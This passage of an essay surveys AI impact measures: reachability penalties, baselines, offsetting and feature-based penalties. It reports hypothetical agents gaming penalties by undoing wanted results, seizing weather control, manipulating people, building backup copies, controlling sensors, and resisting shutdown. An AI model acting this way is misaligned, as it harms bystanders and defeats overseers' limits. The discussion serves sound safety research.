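Relative reachability also needs macrostates, although it fails differently from unreachability without them. In the three-macrostate room with γ = 0.99, moving the vase scores about 0.003 and smashing it about 0.66 if states are macrostates. If states are microstates, the scores fall to about 0.0000003 and 0.00007. Smashing the vase still scores about 200 times higher than moving it, but both penalties are close to zero because no particular microstate was easy to reach in the first place. With a realistic number of microstates, the penalties would be too small to affect any decision.

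The ranking holds only because the toy room shuffles its microstates at random, which in effect coarse-grains them by making all microstates of a macrostate interchangeable. Suppose instead that the room's laws are deterministic. A robot with three possible actions per step can reach fewer than 10^48 exact states in a hundred steps, a tiny fraction of the total. The states it can reach after moving the vase almost certainly do not overlap with those it could have reached from the baseline. Within those hundred steps, both the careful move and the smash lose practically every state the baseline could reach, so they get the same penalty.

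### Learning what cannot be undone

If a table of all states is impractical, an agent might learn from experience which changes tend to go only one way. In *Learning the Arrow of Time*, Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019) let an agent act at random and trained a neural network to assign each state a number h that rises over time on average. For simple systems they could solve for h exactly, and in one version of the solution, h is proportional to how much more likely a state is at the end of a random run than at the beginning. States with broken vases therefore get a high h, because vases that start whole often break and never become whole again. The agent then receives a penalty whenever its action raises h.

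In a test on a 7 × 7 grid with vases that vanish when the agent walks into them, h stayed flat while the agent moved around but jumped each time a vase was destroyed. The jumps were all about the same height, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is about a hundred times the penalty for breaking one. This avoids the shrinking penalties of relative reachability. In Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player can only push boxes, h rose sharply when a box ended up against a wall. The method needs neither a list of states nor a simulation of what would have happened otherwise.

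At the level of particles, the method has the opposite problem to saturation. On a frictionless billiard table, averaged over many random runs, every movement is as likely as its reverse, so h is the same everywhere and the agent is penalised for nothing. Rahaman and colleagues confirmed this with a simulated car in a valley. With friction, h was highest where the car stood still at the bottom. Without friction, h was nearly constant and about ten times smaller. The method therefore works only on a coarse description, such as one that leaves out the molecules that absorb the car's energy.

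The function h depends on the behaviour in its training data. If the data come from a skilled restorer of broken pottery, h rises when a broken vase is made whole and falls when one is smashed. Rahaman and colleagues use random behaviour to avoid this, but a random agent seldom gets far in a complicated environment, and its data don't cover irreversible acts that take skill. When they added a clock to the state, h tracked the clock and rose steadily at every step, although the jumps for vases mostly stayed visible. Two states can also have the same h even though no path connects them, so an unchanged h does not guarantee that the earlier state can still be reached.

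Later methods learn about pairs of states directly. According to *When to Ask for Help* (2022), Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier on an agent's own experience to predict whether a transition is more likely than its reverse. *When to Ask for Help* trains a classifier to recognise states from which the agent cannot recover. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the method of Grinsztajn and colleagues for looking only at a fixed window of time, which misses long routes back, and for judging every kind of action by the same threshold. It replaces the classifier with a running estimate of how often the agent gets back within K steps, and adds a rollback that returns the agent to an earlier state after a misstep. A program can do this in a simulation by loading a saved state, but a robot cannot restore a smashed vase that way.

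Research has continued with *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark that measures how agents cope with different degrees of reversibility when nobody resets their surroundings. The purpose of these methods has shifted to keeping an agent from getting stuck while it learns. An agent can meet that goal and still break many things it will never need.

### What lawyers and economists did with the same problem

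Environmental ethics has its own version of the reachability rule. The philosopher Holmes Rolston III held that people should not disturb an ecosystem in a way they could not later put right (recounted in Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2025, *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*). The US National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to discuss any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that a project would involve.

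Taken literally, such rules are as empty as a penalty on microstates. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, notes that every loss is irreversible because time runs in one direction. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, the afternoon is gone. A government can tear down a highway built in May, but it cannot go back and use the land for something else that month. Whether an act is irreversible depends on how one describes it, and under a narrow enough description every act is. Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word, and asks whether each sense only describes a change or also evaluates it.

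Sunstein treats irreversibility as a matter of degree. A cleared forest can often grow back, so it is useful to ask what restoring it would cost. Permanence alone is not a reason for caution. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but hardly anyone would pay much to prevent it. Caution is warranted only if the loss is large and for the worse. Unweighted relative reachability does not distinguish such losses from trivial ones, because losing a tooth and losing a species could each make half of the states unreachable.

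Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, defines reversibility as the ability to maintain and restore how well a system functions. Reversibility ranges from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with complete irreversibility at the far end. Verbruggen makes this more precise with three variables, each of which has a rough counterpart in the reachability measures.

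- *Duration of impacts* corresponds to the discount. If a forest needs a hundred years to regrow and γ is 0.99 per year, the penalty for felling it is 0.63. With γ = 0.999 it is only 0.10.
- *Revoking costs* are missing from discounted reachability, which counts steps but not what the steps cost. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a state that the agent could reach in one step, but only by accepting a large negative reward, and suggest adding a term for this.
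- *Substitutability* is about whether a replacement counts as a restoration. Verbruggen says that this depends on how much weight one gives to strict identity and how much to function. For the vase, this is the choice between demanding the same glass and accepting another vase that holds flowers.

Choosing a discount factor therefore involves judging which timescale matters. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, makes this judgement explicit. Its latest full assessment, as quoted by Buhr and colleagues, defines a change as irreversible on a given timescale if natural recovery takes substantially longer than "the time scale of interest". That definition considers only recovery without help, whereas reachability assumes the agent's best efforts. The melting of a glacier could thus count as irreversible under the panel's definition even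 if a sufficiently capable machine could reverse it.

Buhr and colleagues examined 91 scientific papers in which reversibility or irreversibility played a substantial part, and found that 74.7 per cent never defined the term. Two influential studies of climate tipping points did at least state their time horizons, a "political" one of less than a hundred years and an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. If recovery takes a thousand years, a discount of 0.99 per year gives a penalty of almost 1, while a discount of 0.9999 gives a penalty of 0.10.

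Economics also offers a reason to keep states reachable. Sunstein describes a 1974 argument by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher about whether to preserve or log a redwood forest. If nobody yet knows how much people will value the forest, and more information is coming, preserving it has an additional value because logging can be postponed but not undone. Economists call this *option value*. Relative reachability similarly preserves options, but it counts every state equally, whereas option value depends on how likely people are to want the option and how much it would then be worth.

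Sunstein adds that preventing one irreversible loss may cause others. Money spent on cutting emissions cannot be recovered, and replacing coal with nuclear power brings lasting risks of its own. Losses also have to be described before anyone can compare them. Sunstein doubts that a single scale can capture what people mean when they call some losses irreversible, such as the extinction of a species, because they mean that nothing else is the same kind of thing as what was lost. The designer of a reachability measure makes this judgement when deciding which states count as the same.

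## Choosing the world to compare with

So far the baseline has mostly been the room before the robot moved. Researchers have proposed two others, and each gives the agent different reasons to act. Write s_t for the actual state at step t, and I(s) for the state that follows s if the agent chooses ∅ for one step. Krakovna and colleagues compare three choices of the baseline state s′_t:

- the *starting state*: s′_t = s₀
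- the world in which the agent *never acted*: s′_t = I(I(…I(s₀)…)), with I applied t times
- the world in which the agent *stops acting now*, which researchers call the *stepwise* baseline: s′_t = I(s_{t−1})

The difference is clear in one of their test scenes, where a vase rides on a conveyor belt and breaks if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off. Suppose it does so in the first step and then stands still, and the vase would otherwise have broken in the third step.

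| | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual world | Off the belt | Off the belt | Off the belt |
| Starting state | On the belt | On the belt | On the belt |
| Never acted | On the belt | On the belt | Broken |
| Stops acting now | On the belt | Off the belt | Off the belt |

### The starting state and interference

Comparing with the starting state requires no prediction, and it works well where only the agent changes anything. It fails where irreversible changes happen without the agent. In Krakovna and colleagues' sushi restaurant example, a dish travels along a belt towards a hungry customer, who eats it when it arrives. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. Two routes there are equally short, but on one of them the agent takes the dish off the belt.

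Suppose there are only two states, one where the dish is whole and one where it has been eaten. Once the customer has eaten the dish, no action can make it whole again. Relative reachability averages the loss of access over all states, so it gives a penalty of 0.5, even though the agent did not cause the customer to eat. If the agent removes the dish from the belt, the penalty stays at 0.

In the test, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8, meaning it mostly left the dish alone. With relative reachability or attainable utility and the starting-state baseline, the agent scored 0 because it took away the customer's food. This shows *interference*, the agent's incentive to stop changes that the world or other people would have caused anyway. Plain unreachability avoided this only because its penalty was already at its maximum, which DeepMind's *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*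 compares to a fixed penalty for every move.

Milk sours, ice melts and children grow up even if an agent does nothing, and each of these changes puts earlier states out of reach. Under the starting-state baseline, the penalty for doing nothing therefore rises as the world changes, and a sufficiently powerful agent would get the lowest penalty by freezing everything in place. The ceiling on the task score does not prevent this, because it rules out drastic plans only if an idle agent has a penalty of zero. Naiff and Goel drop the starting-state baseline for this reason.

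### The never-acted world and offsetting

The never-acted baseline changes along with the world. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the meal adds nothing to the penalty. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), a later paper by Krakovna and several of the same colleagues, explains that the baseline filters out events the agent did not cause. The paper uses its own measure of impact, based on how well the agent could still carry out possible future tasks. It proves that, under this measure, no policy scores higher than the baseline policy in a deterministic world with no current task reward, so an agent without a task there has no incentive to interfere.

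Comparing with the never-acted world causes a problem once the agent has a task, such as rescuing the vase. In the never-acted world the vase is broken, so after the rescue the actual world differs from the baseline for as long as the vase stays whole. Suppose it would take four steps to put the vase back on the belt and let it break. With γ = 0.99, unreachability is then 1 − 0.99^4 ≈ 0.04 at every step. The agent can bring this to zero by returning the vase to the belt after collecting its reward. This is *offsetting*, an agent's incentive to cancel the consequences of its own actions, including the wanted ones.

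A smaller penalty weight μ does not help, because once the agent has its reward, the objective gives it no reason to keep the vase whole. Even a tiny reduction in the penalty is then enough to make the agent break it.

The same reasoning applies to bigger tasks. If an agent cures a disease, more people are alive than if it had never acted, and it could reduce the difference by killing as many people as it saved. If it paints cars pink, it has a reason to stop the owners from noticing. Naiff and Goel add that an agent may offset things it did long ago, perhaps before it had any impact penalty. By then people may have built their plans around the change, and reversing it could hurt them more than the change did.

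### Forcing the world back onto its path

Chaos makes offsetting much worse. Within a few months, the robot's first movement changes the weather, and the world then has different storms from the ones it would have had if the robot had never acted. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, objected to Armstrong's 2012 proposals on these grounds. He expected an agent with such a penalty to deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel out the butterfly effects and force the world as close as possible to the path it would have taken without the AI. He thought that giving some features of the world more weight than others would not solve the problem. At the extreme, the agent would spread across galaxies to keep everything where it would otherwise have been.

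To keep the world exactly as it would have been had the agent never acted, the agent would have to know how that world would unfold. Schimpf and Fluri point out in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* that the never-acted world has to be simulated from the very beginning, in parallel with the real one, so uncertainty builds up. They ran no experiments, but the growth of weather errors supports their argument. If an error doubles every day, it is about 10^18 times as large after sixty days.

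An agent can still have an incentive to control the weather even if it doesn't know what the weather would have been had it never acted. Suppose that the temperature in a town on a given day is equally likely to be 10, 15 or 20 degrees, and that the actual weather has become independent of the never-acted weather. The expected difference between them is then 40/9, or about 4.4 degrees. An agent that held the town at exactly 15 degrees would reduce the expected difference to about 3.3. Controlling the weather this way would produce a world with no storms or heatwaves. This happens because the penalty compares one history with another. If it compared the *chances* of each temperature instead, ordinary weather would match the baseline perfectly and the fixed 15 degrees would not.

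Lindner and colleagues observe that if ordinary actions such as moving about have chaotic effects, an agent that cannot control the weather receives a heavy penalty for all of them and stops acting. If the designer lowers μ so that the agent acts again, the penalty may be too weak to prevent real damage, since it does not distinguish a changed forecast from a hurricane the agent could have avoided. They consider the problem less serious if only unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, have chaotic effects, because the agent can do its normal work without them. On Earth, however, moving about is enough to change the weather.

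### Stopping now

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), by Turner and colleagues, introduced the stepwise baseline to prevent offsetting. Under this baseline, the agent compares each action with stopping now, leaving everything it has done so far as it is. When the agent takes the vase off the belt, it is penalized once, in the same step in which it earns the reward. A step later the baseline also has the vase off the belt, so the agent incurs no penalty for standing still and has none left to cancel. The baseline does not cause interference either, since the customer eats the sushi whether or not the agent stops. The agent also only has to predict one step from a state it has just observed, unless it needs to detect effects that appear later.

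This baseline gives bad results when stopping is dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road. If the agent does nothing in a bend, the car crashes, so the baseline is a crash. Almost anything the agent does preserves more options than that, so it receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. The result is even stranger with a measure that also counts gains, because steering safely round the bend is then a large deviation from the baseline.

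Following the road would be a better default for the car, but that only makes sense for driving. Lindner and colleagues want the baseline to be a policy known to be safe, and they consider designing one for continuous-control tasks an open problem. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* argues instead that the baseline represents what happens by default, which may be bad but is not the agent's responsibility.

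That defence is convincing for the never-acted baseline. If the agent had never driven, the car would still be in the garage, so a crash would count in full. The defence is much less convincing for the stepwise baseline, because the agent drove the car into the bend and is responsible for the crash. Lindner and colleagues note that the never-acted baseline also fails if the agent takes over from a human driver when the car is already moving.

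The stepwise baseline does not remove the incentive to control the weather either. Suppose that each ordinary action adds 1 point to the agent's penalty through its effects on the weather, and that building machinery to steady the weather would add 50 points once. An agent that expects to act a hundred more times would lower its total penalty by 50 points if it built the machinery first. An agent painting cars pink could therefore use paint containing nanomachines that quietly set up a weather-control system. The system would not reduce the impact of the paint job, but it would make every later action disturb the weather less.

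People's reactions to the agent are also difficult to account for. Penalizing the agent for all of them gives it a reason to control people, but penalizing it for none lets it use people to get what it wants. In a comment on *Overcoming clinginess in impact measures* ("clinginess" is a forum name for interference), a reader approved of the stepwise comparison because it penalizes each action only once, but warned that leaving out human reactions would reward manipulation. For example, the agent could talk a visitor into smashing the vase.

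### Testing the baselines

Krakovna and colleagues combined each baseline with several deviation measures. The results for relative reachability depended on the baseline, the discount factor γ, and whether the measure counted only lost states or also gained ones. In the Box test, the agent should avoid pushing a box into a corner, and in the last test, it should leave its off switch alone.

| Baseline and version | Sushi | Vase on belt | Box | Off switch |
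|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Never acted, losses only, γ = 0.99 | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Never acted, losses only, γ = 1 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Never acted, losses and gains | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Stepwise | Passes | Passes | Passes | No result |

The third row avoids offsetting because, with γ = 1, the agent receives no penalty for taking the vase off the belt. It could always put the vase back, so it has no penalty to cancel. But that version ignores every reversible change, however long it would take to reverse. If it counts gains in options as well as losses, the rescue is penalized again. With the vase intact, the agent can reach both the intact and the broken state, instead of only the broken one. It therefore receives a penalty of 0.5 per step for having preserved an option, and it breaks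 the vase to end the penalty.

No version of relative reachability passed all four tests with the never-acted baseline. The stepwise baseline passed the first three, but Krakovna and colleagues could not run their version of it on the fourth, the off switch test, because their method of looking ahead assumes a deterministic world.

The sushi and vase tests also check only whether a penalty creates a new problem, not how much good it does, because an agent without any penalty already scored 0.98 in the vase test. In the Box test, by contrast, the agent does damage without a penalty. None of the scenes contains chaos or a situation like the bend in the road.

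### When the agent should undo its work

Some offsetting is desirable. Lindner and colleagues retell an example from Krakovna's work in which an agent opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. With the stepwise baseline and some look-ahead, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. The penalty is the same whether or not it then closes the door, so it gives the agent no incentive to close it. Under the never-acted baseline, closing the door reduces the penalty because it brings the house closer to the state it would have been in if the agent had never acted.

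Krakovna has described a harsher case. A car must accelerate to reach its destination, and if it then keeps rolling, it will run a red light and hit a pedestrian. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the predicted accident when it accelerates. After that, the accident is what happens if the agent does nothing, so it no longer adds to the penalty, and braking may even increase the penalty. The never-acted baseline would keep counting the pedestrian's death as a difference and give the agent a reason to stop.

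She concludes that penalising delayed effects trades off against preventing offsetting. The agent ought to undo changes that were only a means to the task, such as the open door, and leave alone those that were its purpose, such as the rescued vase. Neither inaction baseline can distinguish the two kinds of change. She prefers to use the never-acted baseline, which encourages all offsetting, and to protect the wanted results through the task reward. If the agent earns a point for every step in which the vase is whole, breaking the vase would lose it a point per step, which easily outweighs a penalty of 0.04.

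Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to protect a finished task may also make the agent ignore harmful side effects of that finished state. Many tasks have no finished state, and the agent earns rewards as it goes. An agent that keeps earning rewards after the task is done has a new reason to resist being switched off. The last objection is the most serious, because a low-impact agent is supposed to be easy to stop.

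Where the task reward cannot be changed in this way, Krakovna suggests restarting the never-acted baseline each time the agent earns a reward. Once the agent has been rewarded for taking the vase off the belt, the baseline becomes a world where it does nothing from then on, and the vase is safe in that world. The agent has not yet earned a reward on the way to the shop, so an open front door still counts against it. This only works if rewards are rare and mark real achievements. If the agent earned a little for every step towards the shop, the baseline would restart at each step and behave much like the stepwise one.

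Naiff and Goel propose another compromise, in which the agent chooses a plan for a fixed number of steps and compares it with doing nothing over the same period. If the plan covers the whole trip out of the house, the agent has a reason to close the door, but it won't start reversing things it did last year. The length of the period is hard to choose because the agent may still offset wanted results within it and can ignore damage that appears afterwards.

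Lindner and colleagues would instead use a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. The agent could offset any effect except the consequences of reaching its goal. This is straightforward for the vase, but for the pink cars someone would have to draw the graph so that owners noticing the colour is a consequence of the goal and nanomachines replicating is not. That brings back the problem of separating a task from its side effects.

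### Paying only for the final state

The robot that lifts a vase and puts it back makes a temporary change, and a penalty could be designed to refund it. Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All’s Well That Ends Well*, study penalties based on a distance between states and prove that the total depends only on the agent's final impact. Naiff and Goel describe a penalty with this property. If d_t is the distance from the baseline at step t, the agent pays

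γd_{t+1} − d_t

at each step. It pays when the distance grows and gets a refund when the distance shrinks. Adding up the payments, with the usual discount, makes all the intermediate distances cancel. If the agent starts at the baseline and stops after T steps, what remains is γ^T × d_T.

If γ = 1 and a vase out of place counts as one unit, the careful robot loses 1 unit of reward when it lifts the vase and regains it when it puts the vase back. A robot that breaks the vase loses 1 unit and never regains it. The method also works with learning algorithms that have no model of the world, and Griffin and colleagues report that it prevented side effects in a range of gridworlds while still letting the agent complete its tasks.

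The refund rewards the agent for closing the front door, but it also lets the agent do anything as long as it cleans up before the end. Damage that appears after step T does not count. With γ = 0.99 and T = 500, the penalty is less than 1 per cent of the final distance, so the agent can gain by delaying the end after it has collected its reward. The method also leaves the choice of baseline open. If the comparison is with the world in which the agent never acted, the rescued vase still counts as a difference at the end, so the agent has a reason to put it back on the belt shortly before then.

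### Two agents that each count as nothing

All of these baselines assume that the rest of the world carries on without the agent, and that world may include another agent. Armstrong noticed that this can hide a large impact. Suppose two AIs share a task, and either would take over all of it if the other stopped. Each compares the actual world with one in which it does nothing. Because the other would have done almost exactly the same things, each calculates an impact close to zero, even though together they may have changed the world enormously.

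An agent could also create this situation on purpose. It builds a backup that would step in if the agent failed. At first the backup changes nothing, because the two together take the same steps the agent would have taken alone. On the next task, each can treat its own contribution as negligible. A designer could require the agent to count the backup's effect on future tasks when deciding whether to build it. But an agent that considers its impact across tasks also has a reason to install weather control in advance.

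Comparing with a world in which neither agent acts would fix this, but someone would have to decide which machines to group together. The Shapley value, from game theory, is a way to divide a joint effect among agents. It adds the agents one at a time, measures the change each makes on joining, and averages that change over every possible order. If either AI alone would produce an impact of 100, whichever joins first adds 100 and the other adds nothing, so each is assigned 50. The shares now add up to the correct total, but an agent with nine identical backups would be assigned only 10, so it could still lower its own penalty by building more of them.

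## Deciding which differences between worlds count

Once a designer has chosen a baseline, the agent still needs a rule for measuring how far the actual world is from it. If the rule counts every particle, all actions get about the same maximal penalty. The main fix for this saturation is coarse-graining, which treats worlds as the same when they agree on a chosen set of features. These could include air pressure, but not the position of a single air molecule. The penalty then depends on which features the designer chooses and how the rule combines them.

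### Twenty billion questions

In Armstrong and Levinstein's setup, the signal that turns on an AI travels along a wire and through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through and turns the AI on, and ¬X is the event that it does not. The AI has low impact if the world given X is not too different from the world given ¬X.

Comparing the probabilities of exact worlds does not work. An exact world either contains a running AI or it doesn't, so no world has positive probability under both X and ¬X. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, the usual measure of the difference between two distributions, is therefore infinite however careful the AI is.

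Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe each world by a long list of values, V. Their examples are the air pressure in Dhaka, the average brightness of the night at the South Pole, the speed at which Jupiter's moon Io rotates, and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. All worlds with the same list form one cell. The penalty is the largest difference that the AI makes to the probability of any cell:

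R = max |P(V|X) − P(V|¬X)|

They call the method "twenty billion questions", after the guessing game with twenty, because they expect to need millions or even billions of features.

These features only have to be numerous and varied enough that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them. Nobody has to care about them for their own sake. An AI that already controlled the world could set every feature back to its expected value, so the features have to reveal a takeover as it starts. This is a reason to penalise the largest deviation at any moment and not just the deviation at the end. But any worthwhile use of the AI will change the distant future, so the largest deviation over all time would be large for every useful plan.

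Nobody has to measure the features either, because the AI estimates them. The definitions can be crude. Armstrong and Levinstein would accept "the output along this wire" as a definition of the closing numbers in Shanghai. In a world without a stock exchange, the wire would carry noise or nothing, and the AI could still compare that output with and without X. Such definitions are much easier to write than a definition of human happiness. But if most of the features are outputs of wires and sensors, the AI could keep the penalty low by controlling the sensors.

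Some features are unsuitable because they depend too directly on X. The AI's own electricity consumption will always show whether it is on, whereas the consumption of a whole county may not. Continuous features also have to be divided into bins, so the designer has to decide how much change matters before the formula can produce a number. For example, a change in air pressure of a thousandth of a hectopascal will usually leave the world in the same cell if the bins are one hectopascal wide, but will always move it to another if they are a millionth of a hectopascal wide.

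The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of features. Three hundred yes-or-no features already give about 10^90 cells, more than there are particles in the observable universe. Armstrong and Levinstein hope that each new feature makes it harder for the AI to find a harmful plan that passes every test. Arbital calls the risk here the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem. If a penalty rules out the AI's best plan, the next best may be a very similar plan that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. A list of a billion features is too long for anyone to check for such gaps. If the designers can't think of a way around the list, that is only weak evidence that a more capable AI can't find one.

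### What the formula measures

The formula also has a problem that no choice of features solves. It appears with only 20 yes-or-no features, which give 2^20 = 1,048,576 cells. Suppose that without the AI, the world is equally likely to be in any cell of one half, and with the AI, in any cell of the other half. Each cell then has a probability of 1/524,288 in one case and 0 in the other, so R is about 0.0000019, even though the two worlds never share a cell.

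*Total variation*, another way to compare two distributions, is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all cells. This equals the largest difference in the probability of any *set* of cells. In this example it is 1, the highest possible value. The table also shows a third measure, the largest change in the probability of any single feature.

| Without the AI | With the AI | R | Total variation | Largest change in one feature |
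|---|---|---|---|---|
| People are alive, 19 other features are random | People are dead, 19 other features are random | 0.0000019 | 1 | 1 |
| All features look random, but the number of "yes" answers is always even | The same, but the number is always odd | 0.0000019 | 1 | 0 |
| People are alive, 19 other features are random | People are alive, the AI fixes the other 19 | 0.999998 | 0.999998 | 0.5 |

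In the first row, the AI kills everyone and the penalty is about two millionths. Adding features was supposed to make the measure stricter, but random features weaken it, because R can never exceed the probability of the most likely cell, and each random feature halves that probability. With a billion random features, the penalty for extinction would have about 300 million zeros after the decimal point.

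R is large only if the AI makes the world predictable, as in the third row. The formula would therefore penalise an AI that forces the universe into one particular state, but not an AI that does one terrible thing and leaves everything else to chance. With 20 features, making the penalty weight μ about half a million times larger would help, but with a billion features μ would have to be multiplied by a number with about 300 million digits.

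Armstrong and Levinstein say that "softer" versions of their maximum might also work. Total variation is an obvious candidate, but it has the opposite fault, because a long enough list of slightly disturbed features brings back saturation. If the AI's presence shifts the chance of a "yes" from 50 to 50.1 per cent for each feature, independently of the others, total variation is 0.001 for one feature, about 0.08 for ten thousand, 0.68 for a million, and practically 1 for a billion.

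Measuring the largest change in any single feature avoids both faults. That change is 1 for extinction and stays at 0.001 for the slight shift, however long the list of features is. This measure also fits Armstrong and Levinstein's picture better than their formula does. They imagine the features as the walls of a box around the world without the AI, and the AI has to stay inside. The reason for taking a maximum is that an average would let a billion unchanged features hide the one that shows a catastrophe. That is a reason to take the maximum over features, but their formula takes it over cells.

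This version misses changes that appear only in combinations of features, as in the second row of the table. That example, with even and odd numbers of answers, is contrived, but an AI might also break the connection between rainfall and harvests while leaving each as variable as before. A designer could add combinations to the list as features, but there are far too many to add them all.

Naiff and Goel restate the method with a vector of features. They take the largest gap between the actual and baseline values of any feature, then average that gap over chance. Because they compare values before averaging, the measure penalises the AI for random differences, as with the weather in the town. Suppose 19 of the 20 features are coin flips whose outcomes in the actual world are independent of those in the baseline. At least one of them will then differ with probability 0.999998, even if the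 AI has not changed any of the odds. Comparing the probabilities of each feature's values in the two worlds avoids this penalty.

### A bucket of water

Even with a better formula, someone has to choose the features. In *Reversible changes*, Stuart Armstrong (2019) uses a thought experiment to argue that this choice requires some knowledge of human preferences. A robot has to reach the far side of a shallow pool. In front of the pool stands a bucket of water with a slightly different balance of salts from the pool. The robot's fastest route is to run straight through the pool, kicking the bucket into it on the way.

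Whether the robot can undo the kick depends on what people care about. If they want roughly the same amount of water, the robot can refill the bucket from the pool. If they want the exact balance of salts, restoring it will take a lot of difficult work. If they want the same molecules, the kick is irreversible.

Suppose, for illustration, that the bucket holds 10 litres of water with 40 grams of salts, and the pool holds 50,000 litres with 35 grams in every 10 litres. If the robot kicks the bucket over, waits for the water to mix and refills the bucket from the pool, it gets 10 litres with about 35 grams of salts. Only about 2 millilitres of the original water returns to the bucket. The last column of the table shows the unreachability penalty for the kick, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step.

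| What has to be the same | How to restore it | Steps needed | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The amount of water | Refill the bucket | 10 | 0.10 |
| The balance of salts | Analyse the water and add what is missing | 300 | 0.95 |
| The exact molecules | Nobody can | – | 1 |

Armstrong gives an example of each, using a bucket of water. The water might be ordinary, somebody might have carefully balanced its salts for an industrial process, or it might be from the last bath that a woman's beloved husband took before he died. In the last case, the widow cares about the water's history, which no list of its physical properties would include. Molecules of the same kind are strictly identical in quantum physics, so even a perfect measurement of the refilled bucket could not show which ones had been there before.

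In an addition to the post, Armstrong argues that the robot can't just avoid all buckets to be safe. Almost every action does irreparable harm according to *some* possible set of preferences, so an agent that avoids all such harm can't do anything. The robot must therefore sometimes kick the bucket, namely when nobody cares about its contents and there is something to gain by kicking it. Whether kicking it is forbidden, allowed or even required depends only on human preferences, so Armstrong concludes that any measure of low impact has to include some part of those preferences.

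### How much the agent needs to know about people

Krakovna largely agreed. In her comments on Armstrong's post, she treated the value of the water compared with the task as a separate question. If the robot is on its way to put out a fire, the designer can choose a small penalty weight so that the robot accepts an irreversible loss.

The other question is how valuable the water is in itself. Krakovna would again put weights on the states that the agent can reach, or on the goals that it keeps attainable. States with the right balance of salts would get a high weight if the water was for a factory and a low weight if it was for mopping the floor. She suggested that people might not have to supply the weights directly, because the agent could infer some preferences from the state in which it finds the world. An unbroken vase in the middle of a busy room is evidence that people have been walking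 around it. A bucket beside a pool is much weaker evidence of what people want, and the agent could mistake bath water that a widow keeps for water that someone forgot to pour away.

Krakovna considers an impact measure still worthwhile if it needs less information about preferences than teaching the AI all of human values would. Armstrong replied that they were "in full agreement". Turner objected that impact measures should not involve working out what people care about at all.

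When Krakovna repeated her view on AXRP two years later, she credited Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, with the point that a useful measure can't ignore values. In one version of the claim, no impact measure can be independent of values, rule out every catastrophic plan and still leave the agent useful. This is a conjecture, but an example makes it plausible. If people had valued their superiority at board games above almost everything else, a program that beat the best human at Go would have been a catastrophe. The match would have been physically the same as the real one, so a measure that ignored values would have to allow the program in both cases or forbid it in both.

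Michael Cohen, another commenter on Armstrong's post, thought that an agent might distinguish the buckets without any information about preferences, by measuring how an action affects a wide range of possible goals. For most goals that involve the water, fresh water with the same salts is as good as the original. Spilling the original therefore sets those goals back by roughly the resources needed to make the mixture again. If the mixture is expensive to make, the penalty is large, and if it has few uses, spilling it affects only a few goals. Cohen was very unsure whether existing measures would behave this way.

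His argument works well for the industrial bucket but badly for the other two. The widow's water is easy to recreate in every respect except the one that matters to her. Things that are hard to recreate also need not be valuable. A chemist would need weeks to reproduce a bucket of dirty water with every contaminant in the right amount, but nobody would want the result. Cohen's second condition, that few goals make use of dirty water, reduces the penalty in this case, but then the size of the penalty depends on which goals are in the set and how many of them involve dirty water.

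Cohen also proposed learning the features from behaviour. The agent would look for a description of the world in which people seem to be pursuing simple goals, and it would treat irreversible changes in that description as impact. Someone watching people in a kitchen can explain much of what they do by where the cups are and whether they are clean, but almost none of it by the molecules in the cups. The agent would learn what people keep track of, which is less than learning what they want. This method might even protect the widow's water if the agent sees her looking after it.

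Naiff and Goel give two further reasons why learning what counts as impact might be easier than learning human values. First, a feature can be useful even if nobody cares about it, as long as a large change in it would also change something people do care about. For example, "the Moon is still there" is a good feature, even though most of the harm from the Moon disappearing would come from the effects on Earth. Second, the measure needs to be accurate only for low-impact actions, meaning those below the allowed limit. It does not need to rank a war against an earthquake correctly, as long as it scores both far above the limit.

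They also suggest handling disagreement cautiously, by counting an act as impactful if it is impactful to any human. If one person rates an act at 0.2 and another at 0.9, the agent uses 0.9. This is sensible for two people but not for eight billion, because almost anything the agent could do would seriously upset somebody. Armstrong's argument about avoiding every bucket applies here too, since an agent that gives everyone a veto can't do anything. Limiting the weight of each person's rating would help, but choosing the limit is a value judgment.

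In practice, Naiff and Goel would have people rate the impact of an AI's actions and train a separate classifier on the ratings. They would do this late in the AI's training, when it already has a good model of the world, so that later changes to that world model do not distort what the classifier has learned. They warn that an AI might still learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes.

### Features from physics alone

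Several people have looked for features that need no information about preferences. Arbital considers adding up how far the AI's action is expected to move each atom, compared with doing nothing. This sum avoids one kind of saturation because it distinguishes large movements from small ones. But if the AI later learned to describe the world in terms of quarks, a penalty on atoms would drop to zero. The measure would need a definition of distance that stayed meaningful when the AI changed its model of physics, and Arbital does not say how to construct one.

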